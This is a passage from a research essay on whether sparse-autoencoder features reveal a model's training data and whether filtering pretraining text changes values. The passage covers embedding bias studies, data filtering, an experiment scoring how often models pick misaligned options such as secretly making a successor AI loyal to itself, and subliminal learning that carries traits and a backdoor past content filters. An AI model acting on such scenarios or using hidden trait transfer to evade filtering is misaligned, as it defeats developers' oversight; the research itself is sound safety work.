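Their argument about technical writing is also incomplete. Pechenick and colleagues documented the growth of technical writing only up to 2000, in older versions of the collection. If its share fell in the newer version, that alone would have made personal phrases more common. The long decline in personal phrases before 1978 fits the same explanation, because scientific writing was taking up more of the collection during that period.

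### Comparing like with like

Researchers who study Google Books can't easily resolve such disputes, because copyright law prevents Google from publishing details of the individual books, but they have found partial checks. *The rise and fall of rationality in language* reports the same trends in fiction, in the rest of the collection and in the *New York Times*. A study of how word meanings change, *Diachronic semantic change in language is constrained by how people use and learn language*, repeats its analysis on a much smaller collection with a fixed balance of genres in each decade.

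Developers are in a better position because they usually know which website or dataset each document came from. They can calculate a feature's rate separately for each source, then combine the rates using the same mix of sources for both corpora. In the example of sermons and forum posts, an equal mix gives 10.5% for both corpora, so the difference disappears. Reading some of the sermons in which the feature is active would then show whether they praise obedience or only use its vocabulary.

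## Whether a model's features reveal what it was trained on

Developers of commercial models usually do not publish the training corpus, so an outsider who wants to know which values shaped a model cannot separate the corpus by source or read any sermons in it. The outsider has only the model as evidence. In the tracing use, an auditor finds a feature for something like praise of obedience and infers that the corpus contained a good deal of it. This inference depends on premise 5, that a model's features reveal its training data.

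### How much a feature should change an auditor's mind

Finding the feature supports the inference only if such features are more common in models whose corpora praised obedience than in models whose corpora did not. The *likelihood ratio* measures how much more common they are:

likelihood ratio = P(feature | corpus held the value) / P(feature | corpus did not)

The auditor multiplies the odds before the finding by this ratio to get the odds after it. Suppose a researcher trains 20 small models on corpora with a lot of praise of obedience and 20 on corpora with almost none, then looks for two features in each model:

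| | Models with the value | Models without it | Likelihood ratio | Auditor's probability, from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 18 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 1.2 | 55% |
| Feature B | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 9 | 90% |

Both features appear in 90% of the models trained on the value. A researcher who studied only those models could not tell that feature B is good evidence and feature A is nearly worthless.

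There are good reasons to expect most features to be like feature A. A model trained on satires of obedience also has to recognise praise of obedience in order to predict how the satire continues. SAEs find word-like features even in networks with random weights. Mahran and Simbeck, who favour tracing, cite evidence that certain features emerge consistently across different models. This supports the view that features represent real structure in language, but a feature that every model has is not evidence about any one model's corpus.

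The ratio also depends on which other corpora the auditor considers. A feature for praise of obedience would be strong evidence against a corpus that never mentioned obedience, but every large web corpus mentions it. The realistic alternative is a corpus that discusses obedience just as often but praises it less.

Several weak features can together provide strong evidence, but only if they are independent. Ten independent features with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 each give a combined ratio of about 6. If all ten respond to the word "obey", the combined ratio is still about 1.2.

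### Word embeddings, where the link to the text is shortest

Researchers have used word embeddings to draw conclusions about training text for about a decade. The link between the two is unusually direct. GloVe, a common embedding method, counts how often each word *j* appears near each word *i* and adjusts the vectors until

wᵢ · uⱼ + bᵢ + cⱼ ≈ log Xᵢⱼ

Here Xᵢⱼ is the weighted count, wᵢ and uⱼ are the vectors for the two words, and bᵢ and cⱼ are learned offsets. An embedding is a compressed table of which words occur together. If tracing fails for embeddings, it is unlikely to work for SAE features, which depend on the text through a language model and then through the SAE's own training.

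Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, devised the standard test, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). They modelled it on a psychological test that measures how quickly people pair two ideas. For each word, such as "geometry", they took its average cosine similarity to a list of male words and subtracted its average similarity to a list of female words. They then compared the scores of two groups of words:

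effect size = (mean score of group 1 − mean score of group 2) / standard deviation of all the scores

If science words average 0.05, arts words average −0.03 and the standard deviation is 0.07, the effect size is about 1.14. A positive value means science words lie closer to male words than arts words do.

Caliskan and colleagues tested GloVe vectors that other researchers had trained on 840 billion tokens from Common Crawl, and found every association they looked for. Flower names were closer than insect names to pleasant words (effect size 1.50), male names were closer than female names to career words (1.81), and European American names were closer than African American names to pleasant words (1.41). The gender scores of 50 occupations correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women who worked in them. They concluded that text corpora contain "recoverable and accurate imprints" of historic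 biases.

These results show that an embedding can reflect real patterns, but they provide little evidence about the likelihood ratio because Caliskan and colleagues had no corpus without the biases for comparison. They got similar results from a second corpus and embedding, which suggests the biases are widespread but also means the test did not distinguish the two corpora.

Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017), in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, compared corpora by using separate embeddings for each decade of the twentieth century. They measured whether the words for occupations lay closer to words for women or for men. On average, the occupation words shifted towards the words for women between the 1950s and the 1990s, as the share of women in those occupations rose. A given score on this measure corresponded to about the same share of women in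 every decade.

In a modern embedding trained on news, census figures accounted for 46% of the variation in the scores. For occupations that people had also rated for how stereotypically male or female they were, the ratings accounted for 66% of the variation and the census figures for 41%. When Garg and colleagues put both into one regression, only the ratings still predicted the scores. So the scores seem to follow what people associate with a job more closely than who does it, which is encouraging for auditing attitudes.

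But some of the associations had nothing to do with attitudes. The occupation closest to White surnames was "smith", because Smith is a common surname. Garg and colleagues noticed this and left the word out of their regressions. An auditor looking at a less familiar list might not notice such a word, and most values have no census data to check the associations against.

### A bias that came from the frequency of names

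van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, came closest to the comparison that a likelihood ratio needs. They trained embeddings on tweets from 214 metropolitan areas of the United States, using the same amount of text from each, and gave every area a WEAT score for how much closer White names were than Black names to pleasant words. They then compared the scores with five other measures of racial hostility or separation:

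| Measure | Association with WEAT score | After controlling for name frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit bias (reaction times) | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Explicit bias (self-reported warmth) | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Racial resentment | −0.19 | −0.05 |
| Opposition to affirmative action | −0.23 | −0.08 |
| Residential segregation | −0.19 | −0.12 |

All five associations in the middle column are highly significant, and stayed significant when van Loon and colleagues controlled for poverty, education, population and region. But three of them are in the opposite direction from what we would expect. Areas with more racial resentment had *less* anti-Black bias in their embeddings.

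The explanation turned out to be how often people used the names. Positive words are more common in English than negative ones, and embeddings tend to place words near others of similar frequency. A rare name therefore ends up closer to unpleasant words, whatever anyone writes about the people who have it. Black names are rare in tweets from areas where few Black people live, so those areas received high bias scores. Once van Loon and colleagues controlled for the share of Black names among the names in the test, none of the associations was significant. The association with segregation shrank least, so name frequency may not fully explain it.

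A high score was about as probable in a place with few Black residents and no unusual hostility as in a hostile one, so the likelihood ratio was about 1. The usual demographic controls did not reveal this, and an auditor would have had to suspect name frequency in particular. The same effect may have inflated the best-known result of Caliskan and colleagues, who had to drop some African American names because they were too rare in the corpus. A later study co-written by Caliskan, which van Loon and colleagues cite, found a strong relationship between the frequency of minority names and their bias scores.

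### Tracing a bias to particular documents

With access to the corpus, a researcher can test directly which documents produce a bias by removing them and training again. Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, define a document's contribution as

contribution = bias with the document − bias without it

Retraining once for every document would take far too long, so the researchers derived an approximation from how GloVe's loss changes when some of the counts change. They used it to predict the effect of removing various sets of documents, then removed the sets and retrained. The predictions accounted for at least 98.5% of the variation in the actual changes. An outsider using SAE features to trace what a model was trained on cannot run a comparable check, because they cannot remove documents from a corpus that the developer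 keeps private.

Brunet and colleagues measured how strongly 20 years of the *New York Times* associated science with men and arts with women, and found an effect size of 1.14. Removing the 1,000 articles that contributed most to it, 0.07% of the collection, reversed its sign. Two corpora that share 99.93% of their articles can therefore have opposite biases on this test. Brunet and colleagues chose those articles for their effect, so an ordinary corpus is less sensitive to removals than this result suggests. Of the 36 sets of documents they removed at random, only two changed a bias significantly.

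Much of the fragility comes from rare words, because a few articles can greatly change a rare word's vector. Many of the most influential articles were about astronomy or contained "hers", and "astronomy" and "hers" were the rarest words in their lists. An auditor who finds a strong bias may therefore mistake the effect of a few hundred obituaries for the newspaper's prevailing attitude.

The articles also show that word associations are not a reliable sign of what a text endorses. "For Women in Astronomy, a Glass Ceiling in the Sky", about unequal pay and recognition, was one of the articles that most reduced the bias. It did so because it put words for women near words for science, and an article arguing that women should leave astronomy could have done the same. Obituaries of male scientists were among the articles that increased the bias, though they need not endorse anything about women.

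### The test on 37 novels

Mahran and Simbeck applied tracing to SAE features, using a corpus small enough for people to know well. The corpus was 37 novels by ten women, from Fanny Burney to George Eliot, totaling about 7.6 million tokens. The language model had eight layers and a perplexity of 60.4 on held-out text, meaning it was on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 60 tokens. It wrote sentences that sounded like the period but made little sense together.

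They then trained eight SAEs, one for each layer, on the model's activations for sentences from the same novels. The SAEs had 29,568 features in total. To find out what the features responded to, Mahran and Simbeck wrote 665 short prompts and labelled each with one or more of eleven concepts: female, male, family, marriage, wealth, emotion, love, scandal, duty, class and society. For example, they labelled "The girl" as female and "His wife" as marriage, female and male.

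They kept the 523 features that were strongly active on 5 to 150 prompts. For each feature, they ranked the prompts by how strongly it was active and calculated its average precision for every concept. For each prompt that has the concept, they found the share of prompts ranked at or above it that have the concept. Average precision is the mean of these shares. If only two prompts have the concept and they rank first and fourth, average precision is (1/1 + 2/4)/2 = 0.75. They assigned each feature the concept on which it scored highest, and a second concept if that score was also fairly high.

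| Concept | Features | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Female | 121 | 0.304 |
| Marriage | 80 | 0.274 |
| Society | 77 | 0.309 |
| Family | 77 | 0.274 |
| Male | 74 | 0.309 |
| Wealth | 22 | 0.216 |

Emotion, duty and love had few features, and scandal had one. Average scores per layer ranged from 0.22 to 0.27, and the best single feature, for "male", scored 0.74.

Mahran and Simbeck also counted how often two concepts shared a feature. Gender, family and marriage formed a cluster in every layer. In the last layer, marriage was strongly linked to society and wealth but weakly linked to love. They interpret this as reflecting the novels, in which marriage is an economic arrangement.

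### Comparing the scores with chance

A random ranking's average precision is roughly the share of prompts that have the concept. Mahran and Simbeck describe the prompts as balanced across the concepts but don't report how many labels the average prompt has. If it has two, each concept covers about 18% of the prompts, and a random ranking would score about 0.19. Each feature is also assigned its highest score across the eleven concepts, which would raise the expected score of a random ranking to about 0.21. The layer averages of 0.22 to 0.27 are not far above that.

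The differences between concepts could also come from the prompts. It is hard to write a short phrase about family, marriage or love without indicating someone's gender, so "female" probably covers more prompts than "scandal" does. If it covers 30% of them, a random ranking would score about 0.31 on "female", slightly above the average for that concept's 121 features. A concept that covers more prompts would also get more features by chance. The 121 features for "female" and the single one for "scandal" may therefore reflect how Mahran and Simbeck wrote and labelled their prompts more than what the novelists wrote about.

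Chance does not explain the best features' scores, such as 0.74 for men. Testing 29,568 features against eleven concepts gives about 325,000 chances for a high score, but the best of that many random rankings would probably still score below 0.4. The score for men is probably high because "he", "his" and "Mr" make men easy to detect, perhaps even in a network with random weights.

### What the agreement with literary scholarship is worth

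Mahran and Simbeck check their results mainly against literary criticism. The strong link between marriage and wealth fits the character in *Pride and Prejudice* who accepts a proposal for financial security. The weak link between marriage and love fits scholarship on *Middlemarch*, in which love rarely leads to a good marriage.

This check would be hard to fail. If the link between marriage and love had been strong, Elizabeth Bennet could have been cited as support, since she refuses two proposals in the same novel and marries for love. If critics could have explained either result, their agreement with one of them is little evidence for it, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. Da's complaint about computational literary studies, that word counts can match a claim about literary history for unrelated reasons, applies fully here.

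Some of the links also come from the labels themselves. A feature that responds to "wife" will rank the prompt "His wife" highly, and that prompt counts towards marriage, female and male at once. The cluster of gender, family and marriage would probably appear in a model trained on any English text that mentions wives, husbands and daughters.

Mahran and Simbeck acknowledge that their results depend on the eleven concepts they used, and that others, such as religion or politics, might have produced different results. They regard this as an advantage because users can choose concepts to suit their purpose. But it is a serious drawback for anyone tracing an unknown corpus, because only themes covered by the chosen concepts can appear. The concepts also describe subjects rather than attitudes towards them.

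Mahran and Simbeck report no comparison with a model trained on other text. They could have trained the same network on 37 novels by men, or on parliamentary debates, and used the same prompts. If marriage had stayed close to wealth in every model, the link would not be evidence about these novels in particular. The appendices list the books, the computing equipment and the remaining graphs, but no second corpus or network with random weights. The study tested the language model on three novels by other women, but only to see how well it predicted them.

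A second corpus would also help show whether a feature reflects the language model's training or the SAE's, since both learned from the same novels. An outsider auditing a commercial model does not have its training corpus and must train the SAE on other text, so some features will reflect that text instead.

Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) use a suitable control in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, though they study a different subject. They continued training one model in two ways, with the same settings and equal amounts of text. One line of models trained only on text written by its predecessor and the other on real text, so any difference between the lines comes from the text and not from the extra training. After five rounds, the smaller model tested had 2.13 times the perplexity on real text when trained on generated text as when trained on real text.

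They also found that an SAE trained on the original model fitted the later models of the first line less and less well. Training the SAE further largely restored its reconstructions, but in the smaller model, classifiers that used only the few most relevant features still did worse than before. So when an auditor adapts an old SAE to a new model, good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that a familiar feature is still as useful.

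### Where tracing works

The strongest evidence for tracing comes from fine-tuning on a narrow subject. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared models before and after such training. They did not use SAE features. They ran both versions on the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary web passages and averaged the difference between their activations at a middle layer:

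difference = average of (activation after fine-tuning − activation before)

The difference was related to the fine-tuning data even though the passages were not. One technique converts the difference into a list of related tokens, which included "stocks", "options" and "investments" for a model trained on reckless financial advice. Adding the difference to the model's activations while it generated text also made its output resemble the fine-tuning data, even when the request was unrelated.

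Minder and colleagues gave GPT-5 information from the activation differences and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had been trained on, with up to five test prompts. Another model graded its answers from 1 to 5. GPT-5 identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning (a grade of at least 2) for 91% of the models. Without the activation differences, it did so for only 39%, even with 50 test prompts. It identified details less often, reaching a grade of 4 for 30% of the models, compared with 1% without the differences.

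The likelihood ratio is high here because the original model serves as a control. Subtracting its activations from the fine-tuned model's removes what the two have in common, so "stocks" is unlikely to appear in what remains unless the fine-tuning was related to finance.

An answer graded as correct could still identify the training data's subject but miss its attitude. For models trained on harmful advice, naming the field, such as medicine, was enough for a grade of 2. For a model trained on documents full of false claims about baking, GPT-5 got a 3 for describing technical cooking instruction.

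A trace can mislead someone who wants to know what the training text said. In one case, developers gave a model a preference for cats by training it on sequences of numbers, an effect known as subliminal learning. GPT-5 concluded from the activation difference that the model had trained on content about cats and pets. It received the top grade for identifying the preference, but it was wrong about the training text, which did not mention cats.

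### Why pretraining is harder to trace

Pretraining has no comparable starting point, because the model begins as a network with random weights. Subtracting that network's activations leaves everything the model has learned, from spelling to chemistry. If a developer released checkpoints from pretraining, an auditor could compare two of them, but the text the model was trained on between them would usually be as varied as the rest of the corpus.

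Varying the fine-tuning data removes the trace. Minder and colleagues suspect that the difference is a kind of overfitting. When every fine-tuning document concerns baking, the model can lower its loss by making baking-related text more likely everywhere, even where the context gives no reason to. Consistent with this, cancelling the difference made the models worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, and made two of the three models they tested better at predicting ordinary text.

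Adding one web passage for every ten documents in the fine-tuning data weakened the trace considerably. With equal amounts of each, GPT-5 did not average above 2 in any setting. The models still largely absorbed the false claims, although one learned noticeably less. So a model can learn the content of its training text without leaving a trace that this method can detect.

Documents that praise obedience might make up 1% of a pretraining corpus, a far smaller share than in any of these mixtures. Minder and colleagues also found that ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. Pretraining corpora also resemble one another. Ceron and colleagues' figures imply that Falcon2's political stances match those in the Pile, which it did not train on, about as well as they match those in its own corpus.

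### When a feature is missing

An auditor may also be tempted to infer that a corpus lacked a value because the model has no feature for it. The likelihood ratio for a missing feature is

(1 − P(feature | corpus held the value)) / (1 − P(feature | corpus did not))

Suppose an SAE finds a feature for a particular value in 40% of models whose training data contained that value and in 5% of models whose data did not. Finding the feature has a likelihood ratio of 8, which would raise an auditor's probability that the data contained the value from 50% to 89%. Not finding it has a likelihood ratio of 0.60/0.95, or about 0.63, which would lower the probability from 50% to only 39%. If the detection rates were 2% and 1%, as they might be for a rare value, not finding the feature would barely change the probability.

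Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of London's boroughs in their largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet, although the model could list all the boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them. An auditor relying on the features would have concluded that the model had never encountered the other boroughs, but asking the model would have shown that it had.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* then measured how a name's chance of having its own feature depends on how often the name appears, using 100 to 200 names each of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. Common names nearly always had a feature and rare ones seldom did. The chance passed 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of features that were ever active. The largest SAE had about 12 million such features, so a name needed to appear roughly once in every 12 million tokens to have a 50% chance.

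A concept mentioned once in 12 million tokens would appear between two and three million times in a corpus of 33 trillion tokens, the size that DeepSeek-AI reports for its larger model. A concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would appear 33,000 times in that corpus, but by the same rule, an SAE would need about a billion active features to be likely to have one for it. These figures are only a rough guide for values, because Templeton and colleagues chose concepts that a single unambiguous word can express, and no such word exists for praise of obedience.

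They also could not tell whether a missing feature reflected the model's training data or the SAE's. The two mixtures were very similar, so the name could have been rare in either or both. A concept without its own feature may also be represented by a combination of other features. Features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City, and features for praise and obedience might likewise represent praise of obedience.

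The size of the SAE can affect whether a theme appears among a model's features. Templeton and colleagues found a group of earthquake features near the feature for San Francisco's Golden Gate Bridge in their two larger SAEs, but the smallest had nothing similar nearby. All three SAEs describe the same model, trained on the same corpus. If an auditor used a small SAE on one company's model and a large one on another's, the second corpus would seem to cover more subjects and contain more values.

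### The moralizing gods

Historians of religion argued publicly over this kind of mistake. In 2019 a team led by the anthropologist Harvey Whitehouse published a study in *Nature* on whether belief in gods who punish wrongdoing helped large societies to form. Using Seshat, a database of historical societies, they concluded that such gods appear only after a society has grown to around a million people.

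Beheim, Atkinson, Bulbulia and colleagues (2021) reported in *Treatment of missing data determined conclusions regarding moralizing gods* that 61% of the original team's data points on moralizing gods were missing, mostly for populations below a million. The original team had counted these gaps as evidence that people did not believe in such gods. But a small society without writing can hold a belief for centuries and leave no record of it. If records become common only once societies are large, beliefs will seem to begin at that point, even if they are older.

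The original team at first defended the result, arguing in *Additional robustness analyses confirm that complex societies precede moralizing gods* that the critics had mishandled cases in which conquest or contact brought the gods from an already complex society. The team later retracted the paper because their own reanalysis had weakened its conclusions, Retraction Watch reported. A notice added to Keio University's 2019 press release about the study, *Big data reveals coevolution of religion and society over 10,000 years*, dates the retraction to July 2021 and says that a revised version appeared in another journal in June 2022. The retraction shows that the published analysis could not support its claim that complex societies came first, but it does not establish that the gods did.

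Features are most often missing for the values that appear least often in the text. An auditor who records these values as "absent" will therefore tend to conclude that corpora contain only widespread values. Recording them as "unknown" avoids this error but leaves the auditor with nothing to report about rare values. To report on them, the auditor would need to measure how often the SAE finds a value that is present, by training models on corpora that contain the value at several known rates and counting how many of the models yield the feature.

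## Whether removing flagged text changes the values a model learns

A developer, unlike an outsider, has the training text, and so can test premise 6 by training one model with the flagged documents and another without them. The premise claims both that text expressing a value teaches a model that value and that removing the text removes the value. Experiments support something like this for knowledge, but there is less evidence for values, and it is more mixed.

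### Filtering out knowledge

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models with 6.9 billion parameters from learning biology that could help somebody make a weapon. A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. The stricter of their two filters then removed every pretraining document that contained at least two of those terms, or 8.42% of the total. When the filtered model had to assess each possible answer separately, it did no better than guessing on questions about this biology, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The model's ignorance lasted through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that the filter had removed.

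Other experiments had similar results. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model's accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33% relative to the random baseline, while it kept its useful abilities. In Rathi and Radford's medical experiment, removing single tokens worked far better than removing whole documents. It raised the computation needed to reach a given level of performance on medical text by a factor of 7,000, compared with about 30 for removing whole documents.

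This kind of filter withholds information from a model but doesn't train the model to refuse to use it. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer.

They also doubt that their result extends to values. They distinguish knowledge, which is precise and comes from a small part of the corpus, from *propensities*, such as toxicity or following a set of principles, which a model can show without any specific knowledge. They suspect that filtering works only for knowledge, and this hypothesis is plausible. If a laboratory protocol appears in 100 documents, a filter that removes 95% of them leaves five. If a million recipes imply that wives do the cooking, the same filter leaves 50,000, and the same assumption also appears in novels, advertisements and sitcom scripts.

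### Filtering text about AI

The experiment closest to a test of premise 6 concerns how a model behaves when told that it is an AI. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, asked whether models misbehave partly because so much of their training text describes AIs that misbehave. Their baseline was the unfiltered model from *Deep Ignorance*. They trained three more models of the same size:

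- *Filtered.* A word list removed most text about AI, along with text that mentioned other intelligent non-human entities negatively. This was 9.30% of the pretraining data. Repeats of the remaining documents filled the gap.
- *Misalignment added.* The unfiltered data plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs do the wrong thing.
- *Alignment added.* The same, except that the AIs do the right thing.

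The test had 4,174 scenarios, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. In one of them, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to its developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The synthetic documents covered scenarios similar to those in the first group of questions ("articles") but not the second ("textbooks"). Here is how often each model picked the misaligned option before any later training:

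| Model | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Misalignment added | 51% | 40% |
| Alignment added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering lowered the rate by 14 and 18 percentage points, which is the best evidence so far that removing pretraining text can change something like a value. But each model comes from a single training run, and the published error bars cover differences in prompt wording, not differences between runs. Tice and colleagues cite evidence that training is fairly stable from run to run, but they lacked the compute to check this themselves because each run took about 20,000 hours on an H100 processor.

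The unfiltered model chose the misaligned option 45% of the time, close to the 50% expected from picking at random between the two options. This result may therefore reflect weak preferences, or strong ones that cancel out across questions, rather than a settled inclination to misbehave.

Adding good examples did much more than removing bad ones. Adding bad examples raised the rate of misaligned choices by 6 points on the article questions and not at all on the others. After the same post-training (further training on conversations and on preferred answers), the model with added alignment text chose the misaligned option 9% of the time when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, against 34% for the unfiltered model. The model with added misalignment text also did better than the unfiltered one. But when Tice and colleagues added misalignment text only late in training, the harm persisted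 after post-training.

An auditor who filters text by the values it endorses can miss text that leads a model to deceive. Most stories and articles about deceptive AI condemn the deception, so the audit's definition counts them as opposing it, and a filter that removed only endorsements would keep them. But a model can learn from a warning what an AI is likely to do, and then do it when a prompt casts it as an AI. In this case, descriptions of deception may influence the model more than endorsements do.

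A filter that selected text by topic would make the opposite mistake, removing helpful text. Many of the helpful synthetic documents show an AI considering a misaligned action and explain why it decided not to take it. A feature for deception by AI could well be active on those documents too, in which case the developer would remove the text that worked best. The experiment can't separate the effects of removing harmful and helpful text, because its word list removed nearly all discussion of AI, favourable or not.

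Values from pretraining can also outlast some later training. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that the value biases of reward models, which score other models' answers, depended on the base model. Preference data did not easily override these biases, although enough of it narrowed the gaps between reward models built on different base models. The paper recommends work on data filtering, but a difference between base models does not show which documents caused it.

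### Toxic text and later control

Developers have been removing toxic text for years, so there is more evidence about its removal than about removing text that expresses any particular value. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that filtering out toxic text made a model generate toxic text less often but also made it worse at recognising toxicity. Filtering out low-quality text also made the model worse at recognising toxicity, but made it generate toxic text more often.

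Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, asked what happens after developers try to make the model behave. They trained models with about one billion parameters on C4, a filtered web corpus, and mixed in posts from 4chan, a largely unmoderated forum, as 0% to 25% of the total. The amount of C4 text stayed the same, and they trained each mixture twice. They then tried several ways to reduce toxicity, including steering, which here meant shifting the outputs of 30 attention heads away from a direction associated with toxicity. The scores below run from 0 to 100, and lower is better:

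| Intervention | C4 only | With 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on good answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferred answers (DPO) | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The first row fits premise 6, since the model with less toxic training text writes less toxic text. In all the other rows, that model writes more toxic text. Those rows are closer to what a developer needs to know, because almost nobody releases a chatbot without post-training.

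Li and colleagues explain the reversal by how neatly the model represents toxicity. They define a feature's *entanglement* as its largest overlap with any other feature:

entanglement of feature *i* = largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other features *j*

Here vᵢ and vⱼ are directions of length one. Suppose toxicity has the direction (1, 0) and slang has the direction (0.8, 0.6), so their overlap is 0.8. Moving an activation 5 units away from toxicity also moves it 4 units away from slang, and the model loses the ability to write informally. If the overlap were 0.2, the activation would move only 1 unit away from slang. In small artificial networks, Li and colleagues found that a feature became less entangled as they added training data that contained it. Simple classifiers also detected toxicity slightly better in the language models whose training data included 4chan.

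Strong steering raised loss on ordinary text more for the model trained on 4chan (to 3.23) than for the clean model (to 2.88). Weak steering is the fairer comparison because it left both models with nearly the same loss (2.65 and 2.63). The benefit also shrank when 4chan made up more than 10% of the data. These are small models, and the right share of 4chan data for a large one could be quite different.

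O'Brien and colleagues drew their distinction between knowledge and propensities to try to reconcile such findings with their own. They also tested models that another group had trained on text filtered for toxicity. Those models were not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than models trained on unfiltered text.

One of Rathi and Radford's results seems to conflict with this. They trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model that had never seen medical tokens refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals elsewhere. They explain that it only had to tell unfamiliar words from familiar ones. It struggled to distinguish neurology from infectious disease, two topics within the removed subject.

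That explanation counts against their expectation that the results would carry over to alignment. They point out that a model trained without toxic text has still seen the words that toxic text uses, and the same is true of most values. A filter could not remove "obey", "duty" and "father" from a corpus without making the language unusable, so a model trained without praise of obedience would still learn those words but would have less practice in telling praise from mockery.

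### What a word list removes

The "clean" corpus in that experiment, C4, had already been filtered to remove every document containing any word from a list of "bad" words. According to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), the list came from a search engine, which used it to keep such words out of autocompleted queries. It included both slurs and the word "sex". The study examined the topics of the removed documents and tested whether the list disproportionately removed text that mentions minorities or uses dialects of English associated with them. *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024), citing this study and another from the same year, reports that blocking pornographic content also reduced the amount of LGBTQ+ text and text in African American English.

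Classifiers have since replaced many word lists, but the problem remains. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that every filter they tested that was based on rules or on a harm classifier, including C4's word list, removed mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men. Quality filters seemed to remove mentions of men at a higher rate, but did not necessarily remove harmful content. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) found that filters and guardrails disproportionately flagged mentions of transgender people, women and Central Americans, even though organisations on different continents had built them. People who judged the content flagged by the pretraining filters would have kept 88.5% of it.

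Errors of this kind can make a corpus more hostile. Suppose it contains 1,000 friendly documents about a minority and 100 hostile ones. A word list removes 400 of the friendly documents because they discuss sex education or use a reclaimed slur, but only 20 of the hostile ones, because most of those are politely worded. The hostile share rises from 9% to 12%, and the number of documents about the group falls by more than a third.

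These audits count what filters remove but don't train a model on the remaining text, so they can't show how much the removal changes a model's attitudes. Even so, anyone who expects a filter to improve those attitudes should at least check whose writing it removes.

### Traits that pass without any visible sign

A more basic objection is that the text responsible for a trait may contain nothing to flag. An example is subliminal learning, the effect that gave a model a preference for cats through sequences of numbers. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported it in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure, which they largely followed:

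1. Instruct a model, the teacher, to love cats.
2. Ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
3. Discard every answer that contains anything but numbers and separators.
4. Fine-tune a second model, the student, on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
5. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student often says "cat". A content filter is no help, since step 3 is already a perfect one.

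Cloud and colleagues' theoretical explanation requires the teacher and student models to start from the same weights. A toy example shows why. Suppose a model has two weights, w₁ and w₂, both initially zero. Its output on number lists is w₁ + w₂, and its preference for cats is w₂. Training the teacher to prefer cats changes its weights to (0, 1) and its output on numbers to 1. The student starts from (0, 0) and is trained only to match that output. Gradient descent raises both weights equally until they reach (0.5, 0.5), so the student acquires half of the teacher's preference for cats. If the student instead came from a different base model whose output on numbers depended only on w₁, the same training would leave w₂ at zero.

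The effect is real but varies with the training method and the prompt. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned their students with LoRA, a common method that leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to them. The *rank* of the correction limits how complex it can be. One student named wolves 8.9% of the time before training. After training on numbers from a teacher that preferred wolves, it named them 1.0% of the time at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256. The rank 32 figure fell to 12.9% when the researchers left out the system prompt used in training. The preference disappeared with full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, and they concluded that the effect is an artefact of LoRA.

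Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, disagree on that last point. They produced the effect with full fine-tuning in Pythia-160M, a much smaller model. They also found that the teacher and student need not share starting weights, though it helps a great deal. For each kind of pair, they counted the students whose preference for the animal exceeded that of every control student:

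| Teacher and student | Students above all controls | Median gain among those |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

In every row, far more students beat the controls than chance alone would produce. But the medians include only those students, so the typical effect between unrelated models is close to zero.

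In their next experiment, they replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn to match how often the teacher put each number first, which destroyed any pattern in the sequences. In Pythia, 40% to 92% of the effect remained, but in OLMo only 5% to 36% did. The student therefore learns partly from an ordinary statistic that anybody could compute, but that has no meaning a feature label could describe.

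Researchers have since extended the effect beyond favourite animals. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a backdoor (a behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off) and some skill at counting letters also passed from teacher to student. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the student trained only on its own writing and picked up the trait through a judging model's scores. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), transfer is most consistent when the teacher and student derive from the same model, but it can also occur between different models when the teacher answers a broad range of questions. Those answers are in ordinary language, which can carry more meaning than numbers can.

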